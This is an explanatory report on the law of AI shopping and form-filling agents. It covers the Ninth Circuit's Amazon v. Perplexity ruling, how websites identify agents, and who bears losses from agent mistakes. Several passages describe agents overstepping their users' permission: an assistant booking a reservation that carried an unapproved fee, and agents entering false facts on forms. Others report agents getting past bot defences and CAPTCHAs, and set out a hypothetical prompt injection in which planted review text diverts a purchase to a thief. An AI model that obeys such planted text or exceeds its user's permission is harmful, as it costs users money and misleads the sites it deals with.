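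A developer might still argue that the user is the one acting. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalls one case that supports this argument and one that weakens it. The first is a copyright case about Cablevision, which let customers record television programmes on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. In the second, from 2007, Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy seats on Ticketmaster's website.

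The comparison with a recorder is limited because pressing its button makes one recording, while the tenant's short instruction leads to dozens of steps that OpenAI's model chooses. A developer that hosts the browser is therefore probably more exposed than Perplexity was. "Buy with Pro" would have been even harder to defend with this comparison, because the Amazon accounts belonged to Perplexity, not the shoppers.

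This gives developers a legal reason to run the browser on the user's device, although a hosted browser may be safer if a malicious page hijacks the agent.

#### An agent that acts on a schedule

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to reorder printer paper on the first Monday of every month, and is on holiday when it places an order. The panel noted that Comet's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it relies on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity's servers. A standing order is still a direction from the user, just as someone who sets a program to run overnight is surely responsible for running it, even if they are asleep.

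The argument that the user accesses the website weakens as the user's instruction becomes vaguer. OpenAI's Dots, for example, can start looking into a refund before the user has thought of one. If the user did not pick the shop or know that the agent would go there, it is hard to say they intentionally accessed its website. If the agent is only a tool, it can't have done so either, which means that either the developer did or nobody did. Judge John Hinderaker asked at the hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent, and the opinion leaves more autonomous agents for another case.

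Scheduled agents also tend to run on the developer's servers, so a court would have to deal with both problems at once.

#### A company's agent on a supplier's portal

If a restaurant chain uses an agent to order vegetables through a wholesaler's website, the chain is the deployer. Since "whoever" includes companies, the chain itself accesses the website, whether a clerk or an agent does the clicking. The dispute would then be about authorisation, which the panel did not decide.

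If the wholesaler's terms only forbid agents, the chain can rely on *Van Buren* and argue that its password still authorizes access. But if the wholesaler writes to the chain to withdraw permission and blocks its account, and the chain finds a way back in, the case looks much more like *Power Ventures*. The August ruling could protect the company that built the agent, provided the browser runs on the chain's own computers, but it would not protect the chain.

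The same logic applies to an ordinary customer. Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring a CFAA claim against its own shoppers if they are the ones who access the site. The panel did not rule this out, but its concern about criminal liability for users suggests that the judges would resist such a claim. *Van Buren* would also help a shopper who has a valid password.

### What the court left to contract

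The opinion says that it does not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. According to Ropes & Gray, a site operator could still sue for breach of contract, unfair competition or trespass to chattels (interfering with someone else's property).

Such claims can succeed where the CFAA fails, as happened later in *hiQ*. The appeals court had sided with hiQ on the CFAA, but the district court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles and using fake ones. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

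Contract law is a less direct route for Amazon. LinkedIn could sue hiQ for breaking hiQ's own agreement, but the people who agree to Amazon's terms when they open an account are Amazon's customers. Suing them would be unpopular, and each one has done very little harm. To reach Perplexity, Amazon would need to show that Perplexity had accepted the terms itself or had wrongfully led customers to break them.

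Goldman sees no easy answer. If courts enforce every term against agents, people could break a contract by doing everyday tasks on websites whose terms they have never read. Without enforcement, though, even a clear refusal like Amazon's has little legal force.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, and the court refused on 10 September 2026. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law than on hacking law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how its own servers behaved. This could matter because the August ruling depended on what those servers do. If evidence showed that they had contacted Amazon directly, the fourth step would fail for Comet too.

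Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Muse's users saw a message saying that the agent's access violated the Conditions of Use that Amazon's customers had agreed to. An Amazon spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which in Amazon's view should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

A block like this needs no court order and affects every customer who uses the agent. But Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, so the block will work only while Amazon can recognise the agent some other way.

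## Identification: how a website can tell an agent from a person

A site operator such as Amazon may want to know whether a program is choosing a visitor's actions, which developer's agent it is, and whom it acts for. A site can know any one of these without the other two.

When the tenant's agent signs in to the insurer's site, the login shows whose policy it is, but not whether the tenant or a program is typing. A mouse pointer that jumps straight from one button to the next suggests a program without identifying whose it is. The site may know for certain only who developed the agent. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, the agent adds a digital signature to every request it sends, but the user can take over its browser at any time, so a signed request may come from a person's click.

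### Names, addresses and puzzles

The simplest evidence is the user-agent string, the label with which a browser or program identifies itself. Google's agent sends a string much like Chrome's with the name "Google-Agent" added, according to its entry in a directory run by the web security company Cloudflare (Cloudflare Radar, *Bot Information for Google-Agent*). Any other program can copy that string. An agent can also have an innocent reason to omit its name. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent running in Chrome may present itself as Chrome so that pages display properly.

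Developers can also publish the network addresses their agents use. This works poorly for an agent that runs on the user's own computer, because it shares the user's home connection. Some hosted agents send their traffic through household connections, so their addresses look like those of home users.

Site operators write robots.txt files for crawlers, which they list by name. Compliance is voluntary, and an agent that presents itself as Chrome matches none of the names. Operators also cannot use the file to let an agent submit one claim for a customer while forbidding it to copy the whole site.

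CAPTCHAs test whether a visitor is a person instead of asking the visitor to identify itself. Even a CAPTCHA that works as intended can let an agent through, because a user can solve the puzzle and then hand the browser back to the agent.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues tested such defences in early 2026 for *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026). They built websites with different protections and told six agents to visit each one and submit a three-field form. People passed every test, and the table shows the results for four of the agents in their ordinary modes.

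| Defence | Claude for Chrome (Sonnet 4.5) | ChatGPT agent | Browser Use (local) | Skyvern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Filter on user-agent strings | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Google reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors in the background | Passed | Passed | Passed | Blocked |
| Prosopo CAPTCHA | Passed | Passed | Blocked | Timed out |
| Anubis, which makes the browser do a calculation | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
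| Cloudflare Turnstile, which checks the browser | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Passed |
| Cloudflare's free bot blocking | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The first two defences stopped only Scrapy, a conventional scraping program that obeys robots.txt by default. OpenAI had trained Operator's model to leave CAPTCHAs to the user, but ChatGPT agent clicked Prosopo's verification button itself. Hosted versions of Browser Use and Skyvern connected from 35 and 34 networks, so a list of addresses would have done little to identify them. Attempts at disguise sometimes backfired. Browser Use's "stealth" mode failed tests that its ordinary mode had passed, partly because its traffic came from addresses that Google and Cloudflare already distrusted.

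### Signed requests

A digital signature is much harder to copy than a label. RFC 9421, a technical standard published in 2024, sets out how to sign a web request, and Web Bot Auth is a proposed way of using it for bots and agents. Under the September 2026 draft by Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, signing and checking go as follows:

1. The developer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at an address on the web.
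2. For each request, the agent's software assembles a short text that includes the site's address, the location of the public key, the time of signing and an expiry time.
3. The software signs this text with the private key. It attaches the signature to the request, along with a list of what the signature covers and the location of the public key.
4. The site fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and rebuilds the text from the request it received.
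5. The site checks the signature against the rebuilt text. If they match and the signature has not expired, someone who holds the developer's private key signed it.

In August 2025, Willison captured a request from ChatGPT agent. Its user-agent string named Chrome, but its signature pointed to chatgpt.com and expired after an hour.

A signature that covers only the site's address is valid for any page on that site until it expires, so someone who intercepts it can reuse it there. Developers can limit this reuse by also signing the page's path, as OpenAI did in Willison's example. The draft doesn't require a signature to cover a form's contents. Ordinary encryption makes it difficult to alter the tenant's answers on their way to the insurer, but the signature alone would not prove what those answers were.

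Keys can also leak. The draft has no way to cancel a stolen key at once, so the key keeps working at each site until that site refreshes its stored copy. A genuine signature can fail if a site makes a mistake when rebuilding the signed text. Engineers at SeatGeek, a ticket seller that checks ChatGPT agent's signatures, list several such mistakes, such as including search terms in the page's path.

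Even a perfect check answers only the second of the three questions. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature does not show whether the agent is benign or has permission to make the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, so a signature doesn't prove that an AI model is involved.

### Recognising agents by their behaviour

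An agent that doesn't identify itself still leaves traces. Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each through seven test pages. For comparison, 30 people went through the same pages, and three conventional crawlers explored the site. The researchers recorded the timing of requests, the technical details of each connection, the headers (the information a browser sends with each request), and every click, key press and mouse movement.

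The classifier identified all the agents and people correctly from behaviour alone. It identified 86% of visitors from timing, 82% from headers and 77% from connection details. It never recognised Gemini from headers or connection details, which were almost identical to those of Claude and ChatGPT, but it could tell the three apart by their behaviour. It also recognised Skyvern by its behaviour, because Skyvern put text into boxes without pressing any keys.

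The perfect score is limited evidence of how well the method would recognise real visitors. All 30 people used the researchers' own laptop, so the sample had none of the variety of real visitors' devices. The sample was also small, and a method that misjudged one person in 20 would still have about a 21% chance of getting all 30 right. Collecting enough behaviour to judge a visitor also takes time. After three requests, the combined method scored only a little above 0.6 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false identifications.

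Small error rates matter because most visitors to many sites are people. If a share a of visitors are agents, and a detector catches a share c of them but wrongly flags a share f of people, then

share of flagged visitors who are agents = ac / (ac + (1 − a)f)

Suppose 1% of an insurer's visitors are agents, and its detector catches every agent but also wrongly flags 1% of people. If the insurer blocked every visitor the detector flagged, about half of those blocked would be ordinary customers.

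A larger experiment tested whether methods for recognising agents also work on new types of task. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, ran seven agents 1,000 times each on flight booking, shopping and forum tasks, and had 56 students do the same tasks on their own computers. The agents' pointers jumped to their targets, while people's left a continuous trail. Several agents pasted text or filled in fields with code instead of typing. A classifier trained on this behaviour had an F1 score of 0.999, but its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on types of task that were not in its training data. Adding details of the browser and device raised this to between 0.93 and 0.97.

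There is fairly strong evidence that sites could recognise the agents of early 2026 if they collected enough data. The evidence is weaker for agents designed to imitate people, because neither study tested a determined attempt to do so. People who paste from a password manager or navigate by keyboard might also look more like agents than the studies' volunteers did.

### What developers do

At the end of 2025, few agents were easy to identify. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 30 agents in their index published stable user-agent strings and network addresses. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome traffic from home or local connections, and Browser Use advertised that its agent could browse "like a human". Only ChatGPT agent signed its requests. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documentation that the agent told users or other parties by default that they were dealing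 with an AI.

Adoption has grown since then, mostly among agents that run on developers' servers. Google's *Changelog* records that the company added the Google-Agent label and published its addresses in March 2026, followed by instructions for checking signatures in May. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says only some requests carry signatures and advises sites to keep checking addresses too. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser signs its requests, and four companies that host or protect websites, including Cloudflare and Akamai, check the signatures automatically. A small site that uses one of these services may not need to write any code.

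Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern as agents that do not sign their requests. OpenAI therefore signs requests from its hosted agent but not from the one in its Atlas browser. One likely reason is that a hosted agent's private key can stay on the developer's servers, whereas a key stored on millions of users' computers would be much easier to steal.

Developers also have a commercial reason not to identify their agents. When Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, Manus was the only one of the seven agents that could not complete the tasks. Manus was in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so it was probably blocked because it had identified itself.

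### Should identification be compulsory?

If identification is voluntary, developers whose agents identify themselves risk losing access to sites that rivals' unidentified agents can still use. Requiring all agents to identify themselves would reduce that disadvantage.

Site operators' first reason for wanting agents to identify themselves is security. Criminals use automation to try stolen passwords and buy up tickets, and a malicious page can hijack an honest agent. If the insurer knew that an agent was filling in a claim, it could ask the tenant to confirm the cause of damage separately. But criminals will not sign their requests truthfully, and Meunier and Major say their protocol is meant for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Site operators can reply that once honest agents sign, they can treat the remaining automated traffic more strictly, but they would still have to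 tell that traffic apart from people, who don't sign either.

Cost is another reason to identify agents, since bots can slow a site down and raise its hosting bills without bringing in advertising revenue. This is a good argument for limiting heavy traffic, but a weaker one for identifying an agent that files a single claim. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* argues that a site can prevent large-scale abuse by limiting each visitor's requests, without learning who the visitor is.

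Fraud is a stronger reason to keep records. If hundreds of similar false claims arrive through different customers' accounts, knowing that they all came from one developer's agent would help the insurer find the cause. The insurer could not learn this from the logins, which identify only the customers.

Perplexity argues that an assistant acting on a user's request should be treated like the user. A shop doesn't normally ask whether a customer chose the groceries or sent someone else, and the account holder pays either way. The comparison is reasonable for a purchase the user specified, but less convincing for an agent that serves millions of people, relies on one company's model and can mistake a web page's text for an instruction. Many forms also ask whether someone is completing them on another person's behalf, so a website can treat an assistant fairly and still ask it to identify itself.

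Perplexity could respond that disclosing its agents invites sites with rival products, such as Amazon, to discriminate against them. EFF argues more broadly that cryptographic identification would let sites block competitors, researchers, archivists and anyone who has not paid for access. A site can also admit an agent but show it different content than it shows people. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), which examines this practice, cites a Digiday report that Time had started serving advertisements to AI agents.

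Supporters of signatures can reply that sites already block bots, often crudely. A small developer that rents a server may use the same IP addresses as spammers, and a signature would let it build its own reputation. But a signature helps a new developer only if sites judge agents by their conduct, rather than admitting only a short list of approved companies.

Privacy is an argument both for and against requiring agents to identify themselves. Compulsory identification could expose what people read or compare without logging in, especially if it named the user. But if agents stay anonymous, sites have more reason to record everyone's typing and mouse movements to detect them. Mozilla also opposes systems in which a device has to prove that it runs approved software, because they would let a few hardware and operating system companies decide who can use the web.

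A duty to disclose seems easiest to justify when an agent signs in and changes something, such as a claim or an order. The site already knows who the customer is, so naming the agent's developer reveals little more about the customer. The case is much weaker when an agent only reads public pages. Even for claims and orders, a law would probably have to limit when sites could refuse an agent that had identified itself, or the duty would mainly help large sites exclude competitors.

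### Linking an agent to someone accountable

An agent's signature leads to a web address, which may not reveal who runs the agent. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a "card" on which the operator publishes its identity, the agent's purpose, the expected traffic and its keys. The website's owner would then know which company to contact. But the operator writes the card itself, so someone would still have to check that the company exists and is responsible for the agent.

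*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes identifying the user as well. Each request would name the agent, the person it represents and what it intends to do, and would carry a token showing that the person had delegated the task. A registry of operators would hold the public keys. This would answer all three questions for the tenant's claim, but sending the same header with every request would let unrelated sites track the tenant across the web. For this reason, Meunier and Major advise against tying a signing key to an individual.

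*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to vet agents without naming them to sites. An agent's operator registers with an organisation called an anchor, which might check that the operator is a registered company. To show a site that the anchor has approved it, the agent uses a zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement without revealing the details behind it. The site then issues a credential with a usage limit. The site learns which anchor approved the agent, but not which of the anchor's members sent the request.

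This would protect the insurer from a flood of requests and make it harder to exclude a particular competitor. But the insurer could not use the credential to block one badly behaved agent or trace a series of false claims to its operator. Even the anchor could not link a credential to the member that used it. The insurer would have to rely on other evidence, such as the customers' logins, or stop accepting any of that anchor's agents.

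## Liability: who answers for a wrong order or a false form

Even if the insurer can tell which developer's agent filed the tenant's claim, it still doesn't know who should pay for a mistake in it. That depends on three legal ideas that are easy to confuse.

### Bound, liable and at fault

A person is bound by an act if the law treats it as theirs, so that a contract or signed statement takes effect against them. They are liable if they have to pay for the harm the act caused. They are at fault if they meant to do wrong or took less care than they should have.

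Whether someone is bound by an order or form, whether they were at fault, and whether they must pay for any harm are separate questions. Someone who orders the wrong shoes by honest mistake may be bound by the order without being at fault. The maker of a kettle that explodes can be liable to the injured owner even if its factory took every reasonable precaution. A driver who runs a red light on an empty road is at fault but has caused no harm to pay for. When the tenant approves a claim in which the agent has entered "burst pipe", the tenant is probably bound by the declaration, but that doesn't settle who bears the insurer's loss or whether anyone was careless.

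### Why the software can't answer for itself

People call an AI system that books a table an agent, but in law an agent is a person. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from a lobby group for US retail banks, quotes the standard American definition of agency, in which one person, the principal, agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. The agent then owes the principal loyalty, obedience, disclosure, care and confidentiality. For example, an estate agent working for a buyer must disclose any payment from someone else and get the buyer's consent.

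A program can't consent to be a legal agent or owe anyone loyalty, and it has no money to pay damages. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, therefore treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, much as the Ninth Circuit treated Comet's assistant as a tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent", but only to mean a program that acts without a person reviewing each step.

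Responsibility has to fall on the user, the developer, the deployer or the site operator. Any of these can be a company, and a company can be a legal agent. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes a case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. A court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the software was acting as the employers' agent, so Workday could be directly liable.

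Whether a developer counts as its user's agent could matter a great deal for products such as Muse, because Meta plans to take a cut of the transactions. A human agent's duty of loyalty would require disclosing that interest. If Meta is only supplying a tool, that duty may not apply, though hiding the interest could still be a deceptive practice under consumer law.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they were not careless or that the harm had another cause. The law creates no new right to compensation, so the injured person still needs a claim under some other rule.

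### A washing machine that doesn't fit

Suppose the tenant needs a washing machine for a 24-inch gap. The agent chooses one, shows the brand, price and delivery date, and asks for approval. The tenant says yes, and a machine 27 inches wide arrives.

The tenant is almost certainly bound. Under UETA, two parties can form a contract through their programs even if no person reviewed the terms, and here a person approved the purchase. The shop had no reason to suspect a mistake. An order for 500 apples from a household that usually buys five might be different, because courts sometimes release a buyer from a mistake that the seller should have noticed.

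UETA also lets an individual who makes a mistake while buying from a seller's automated system cancel the purchase if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The buyer must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right by contract.

The rule was written with human typing errors in mind. A court might treat the agent's choice as the tenant's own mistake, since the agent is the tenant's tool, or it might decide that no individual made an error while dealing with the shop. The question hardly matters at an ordinary checkout, where a page showing the full order before payment gives the buyer a chance to correct it. But a shop that makes purchasing easier for agents by letting them order through a single function call may have no such page, which could make it easier for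 customers to cancel.

The payment rules don't help the tenant, who approved this payment. A negligence claim against the developer would also be difficult. The tenant would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and caused the loss by breaching it. US courts often reject such claims when the only loss is money, and limit the parties to the remedies under their contract, which here is the developer's terms of service. Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that such terms would give consumers much protection, or that many consumers would sue over small sums.

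In practice, the outcome will probably depend on the shop's returns policy. In the EU, consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. The tenant would lose some time and a delivery fee.

Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, recounts a *Forbes* report about an investor who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he faced a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved. The restaurant can say that it received a normal booking and held the table. His complaint against the developer is much stronger than the tenant's, because the agent did something he hadn't asked for and gave him no chance to refuse.

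### A false income figure

Suppose someone uses an agent to apply for SNAP, the main US food benefit. Their payslip shows $900 for two weeks' work, but the agent enters $900 as their monthly income, which is actually about $1,950. The applicant signs without noticing the error, and the household receives too much in benefits.

Applications for public benefits are governed by benefits law, so the contract rule on input errors doesn't apply. Under the SNAP regulations, a household has to repay an overpayment whether the mistake was its own or the agency's, and even if a human representative supplied the wrong figure on its behalf. It would be odd if the household didn't have to repay because software had supplied the figure instead.

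The penalty depends on fault. A household member who intentionally makes a false statement loses benefits for a year after a first violation, but the agency has to prove intent by clear and convincing evidence. An honest failure to spot the agent's mistake shouldn't meet that standard, though telling the agent to enter whatever figure would get the application approved probably would. A harder case is an applicant who declares they have read the answers but never opened the page. That is careless, and the declaration is untrue, but it doesn't prove they meant to misstate their income.

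The developer, or a charity that deploys the agent for its clients, may well have been careless if the agent never checked whether the payslip covered two weeks or a month. The applicant would still struggle to recover the overpayment from either of them, because the household was never entitled to that money. A claim for bank charges or lost time would make more sense, but it would meet the same resistance to negligence claims for purely financial loss. The site operator may share the blame, because people as well as programs can easily make this mistake when a box is labelled only "income".

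The tenant's insurance claim works similarly. US home insurance policies commonly let the insurer refuse cover when a customer intentionally misstates something important. A tenant who honestly missed "burst pipe" should be able to correct the claim, but would normally have to return any money the policy doesn't provide for an appliance leak. The agent's log could be valuable evidence because it would show that the tenant wrote "flood" and the agent chose the false answer.

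### An order diverted by planted text

A user asks an agent to buy a $300 phone. A customer review on the shop's page contains instructions for AI agents to send orders to a new "collection address". The agent follows them, and the shop sends the phone to a thief. The shop has been paid and has delivered to the address it received, so the user asks their bank for the money back.

Regulation E sets the main rules for US debit cards and bank transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The consumer's loss is then normally capped at $50 if they report it within two days of discovering it, and at $500 if they report it later but within 60 days. After that there is no cap. The bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

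There is an exception if a consumer gives a card or password to someone who then exceeds the consumer's instructions. The consumer is then fully liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Liability for the $300 phone may depend on which situation between people a court thinks the case resembles.

- **A relative who overspends.** The user gave the agent access and it went beyond its instructions, so the user pays.
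- **A thief.** The attacker used the user's account to buy something for himself. If he had tricked the user into handing over a card and then used it, the payment would be unauthorised.
- **A shopper who falls for a scam.** The user, acting through a tool, sent the order to the wrong address. Regulation E generally doesn't protect people who are tricked into making a payment themselves.

The thief comparison seems closest, but the attacker never held the card or the password, and the rule concerns who started the transfer. The reasoning that protected Perplexity would help the bank, because if the user is the one acting when an agent clicks, then the user started the payment. If the agent runs on a developer's server, the bank could also argue that the user had given the card to the developer, a legal person, and that the overspending exception applies.

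The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) raises the same problem, using the example of an agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets. It notes that the errors banks must deal with also include an "incorrect" transfer. That category seems to fit cases where a bank moves the wrong sum better than cases where it correctly pays for a mistaken order.

Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised purchases at $50, but the cap excludes purchases by anyone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority". The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear whether letting an agent shop gives it that authority. The card networks voluntarily promise that cardholders won't pay for unauthorised transactions, but this raises the same question.

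#### Was the developer careless?

The thief is at fault but probably can't be held to account. The shop published the review, but Section 230, a US federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what users post. That leaves the developer, which knew that planted text could misdirect its agent.

In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for carelessness as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

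B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose thieves divert one order in 10,000, at an average loss of $300. The expected loss is three cents per order. An automatic check that stopped half of these thefts would save 1.5 cents per order, so a developer that left it out would be careless if it cost less than that.

Asking the user to examine every order is more expensive. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 33 seconds to decide when shown the clearest approval prompt. At $20 an hour, that is about 18 cents of the user's time, six times the expected loss. On these invented figures, lawmakers would have good reason to require better automatic checks before requiring more confirmations.

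#### What the EU's new product rules cover

In the EU, a person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Directive 2024/2853 extends this rule to software, including AI systems and software that runs on a remote server, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and weak protection against cyberattacks can count as a defect. A developer's liability to the victim isn't reduced if a hacker helped cause the harm, and the developer can't exclude that liability in its terms of service.

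The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It does not cover property or data used only for work, or purely financial loss. If planted text made an agent delete a family's photographs, the family might have a claim. Someone who paid $300 for a phone that was diverted to a thief probably would not, and neither would the tenant with the oversized washing machine or the SNAP applicant. The new rules will therefore change little for most mistakes on forms and orders.

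### What banks tell their customers

Several US banks have responded to the uncertainty by rewriting their terms. In November 2026, Citi (2026) added a section on third-party AI agents to its online user agreement, in which it cautions customers against using them. If a customer gives an agent access anyway, Citi will treat whatever the agent does as authorised, even when it contradicts the customer's instructions. If the agent's copy of the password leaks, Citi will also treat anything done with that password as authorised.

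Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) and Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking* describe milder versions.

| Bank | Terms in force | Agents covered | How the bank treats an agent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citi | November 2026 | Third-party agents, not Citi's own | As authorised by the customer, including errors and the use of leaked passwords |
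| Wells Fargo | 24 November 2026 | Third-party AI tools | May treat them as coming directly from the customer |
| Truist | 14 January 2027 | Any agent; customers may use only approved connections, and none is approved yet | May treat them as authorised, subject to law, until the customer changes the password or withdraws permission |

*AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that PNC and Citizens took a position similar to Citi's in the same week. PNC changed its terms, while Citizens emailed a warning to its customers. JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced similar policies in October. The reports of a broad shift are therefore right, but the evidence is firmest for Citi, because its published agreement sets out the rule in detail.

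These terms may not hold up in court. The federal law behind Regulation E forbids agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers, so a bank can't turn an unauthorised transfer into an authorised one by contract. Truist's version fits this law fairly well, because customers can already end their responsibility for someone else's transfers by telling the bank. Citi's rule on leaked passwords looks the most doubtful. A thief who steals a password from a developer's server is not the party the customer gave it to, and under Regulation E a bank can't increase a customer's share of the loss because the customer was careless.

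Citi has a better argument when the agent itself makes the mistake, and that part of its agreement applies except where the law provides otherwise. Small businesses are more exposed because Regulation E protects only consumers. Truist is adding the same provisions to its business agreement.

The banks have real security concerns, but they also have a commercial interest in restricting agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. That doesn't make the terms unreasonable, but because Citi exempts its own agents, a customer's risk depends on who made the software as well as what it did. In December 2026, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses from AI agents onto customers, according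 to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

### Unattended filings for customers

An accountancy firm uses an agent to file annual reports for 400 small companies, and nobody watches it work. The registry redesigns its form, and the agent misreads a new box and gets 2% of the filings wrong. The eight affected companies each receive a $200 penalty.

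The companies authorised the firm to make the filings, so they are bound by them and the registry can charge them the penalties. But their claim against the firm is much stronger than the consumers' claims in the other examples. The firm is a legal person acting on their behalf, so it is their agent in the full legal sense and owes them a duty of care, and it has a contract with them. Courts are generally more willing to award damages for purely financial loss against a professional adviser than against a stranger. The firm also can't argue that the customer approved the wrong answer, because it never asked for approval.

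A company can't blame its software, as Air Canada learned in a 2024 case in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare afterwards. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It found the airline responsible for everything on its site and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

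*Moffatt v. Air Canada* gives the accountancy firm's customers limited support. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot gave information but took no action, and the airline was answering for software on its own site. The case therefore offers little guidance on a user's own agent that makes a mistake on someone else's site, where the user is both the agent's customer and the person who put it to work.

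After compensating its customers, the accountancy firm may try to recover the $1,600 from the developer, but their contract will probably limit the amount. If the developer's liability is capped at $1,000 in fees, the firm bears the other $600. The cap does not affect the eight companies. As Frankfurt Kurnit points out, agreements between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators".

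The firm also has to find out what happened. Vogel, who runs the non-profit EqualAI, describes a simulated crisis it staged for executives. The imaginary company's records were too sparse to reconstruct what an agent had done, and its contracts did not establish who would be responsible for errors. Vogel also cites a public record of 59 incidents involving agents since July 2025, which took a median of 70 days to come to light. An agent that files forms every day could repeat a mistake many times before anyone noticed.

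### Signed payment mandates

Many of these disputes depend on what the user authorised. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper allowed. A payment mandate is a signed digital record intended to supply that missing information.

Google announced one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. If the user is present, a purchase works roughly as follows:

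1. The agent finds a product and asks the shop for an offer.
2. The shop signs a description of the basket and its price, which commits it to those terms.
3. The user's device displays the basket. If the user agrees, the device signs it with a private key.
4. The bank or card network receives a separate record showing that an agent took part and whether the user was present.
5. In a dispute, the parties compare the signed basket with the actual purchase.

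If the user won't be present for the purchase, they sign a set of limits in advance, such as a type of product, a maximum price and an expiry date. The agent can then buy within those limits without asking again.

This works well for limits that a computer can check. If Instinct's user had signed permission to search but not to book, the $200 reservation would clearly have exceeded it. With the diverted phone, a signed basket that included the delivery address could expose the change if the user noticed the unfamiliar address before signing. But a signature doesn't clarify a vague request. The Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of "the best laptop under $500" for a 13-year-old. A mandate can prove that the laptop met the price limit, but not that it was the best.

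A signature also does not show that the user understood what they signed. The tenant's signed basket might list the washing machine by its model number, which would not show whether the tenant knew it was 27 inches wide. Mandates may leave careless users worse off, because the bank currently has to prove that the customer authorised a payment, and a signed basket would make that much easier. This is fair if the screen showed the important details in plain language, but much less fair if people sign as readily as they approved unsafe requests in the experiments.

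A similar record could help with forms. The SNAP applicant might sign a page stating "monthly income: $900, taken from a payslip for two weeks", which would at least let them see the error. But payment mandates cover only payments, so a public agency would have to design its own version.

American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* identifies two open questions for banks. Mandates address the first, which is how to confirm that an agent has authority to act, but not the second, which is who bears the loss when the agent makes a mistake.

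### Who should bear the loss?

The case for leaving losses with the user is that the user chose the agent, set the task and benefits from the time saved. Someone who has to pay for mistakes will also give narrower instructions and hesitate before handing over a bank password. However, users can't inspect or repair the model, and in the experiments on approval they often missed errors on the screen in front of them. Making them pay for mistakes they can't prevent would do little to reduce mistakes. Users do control some things, such as how much they let an agent spend and how quickly they report a problem. That is a good argument for making them bear a limited share of the losses, as Regulation E does with its $50 and $500 caps, but not all of them.

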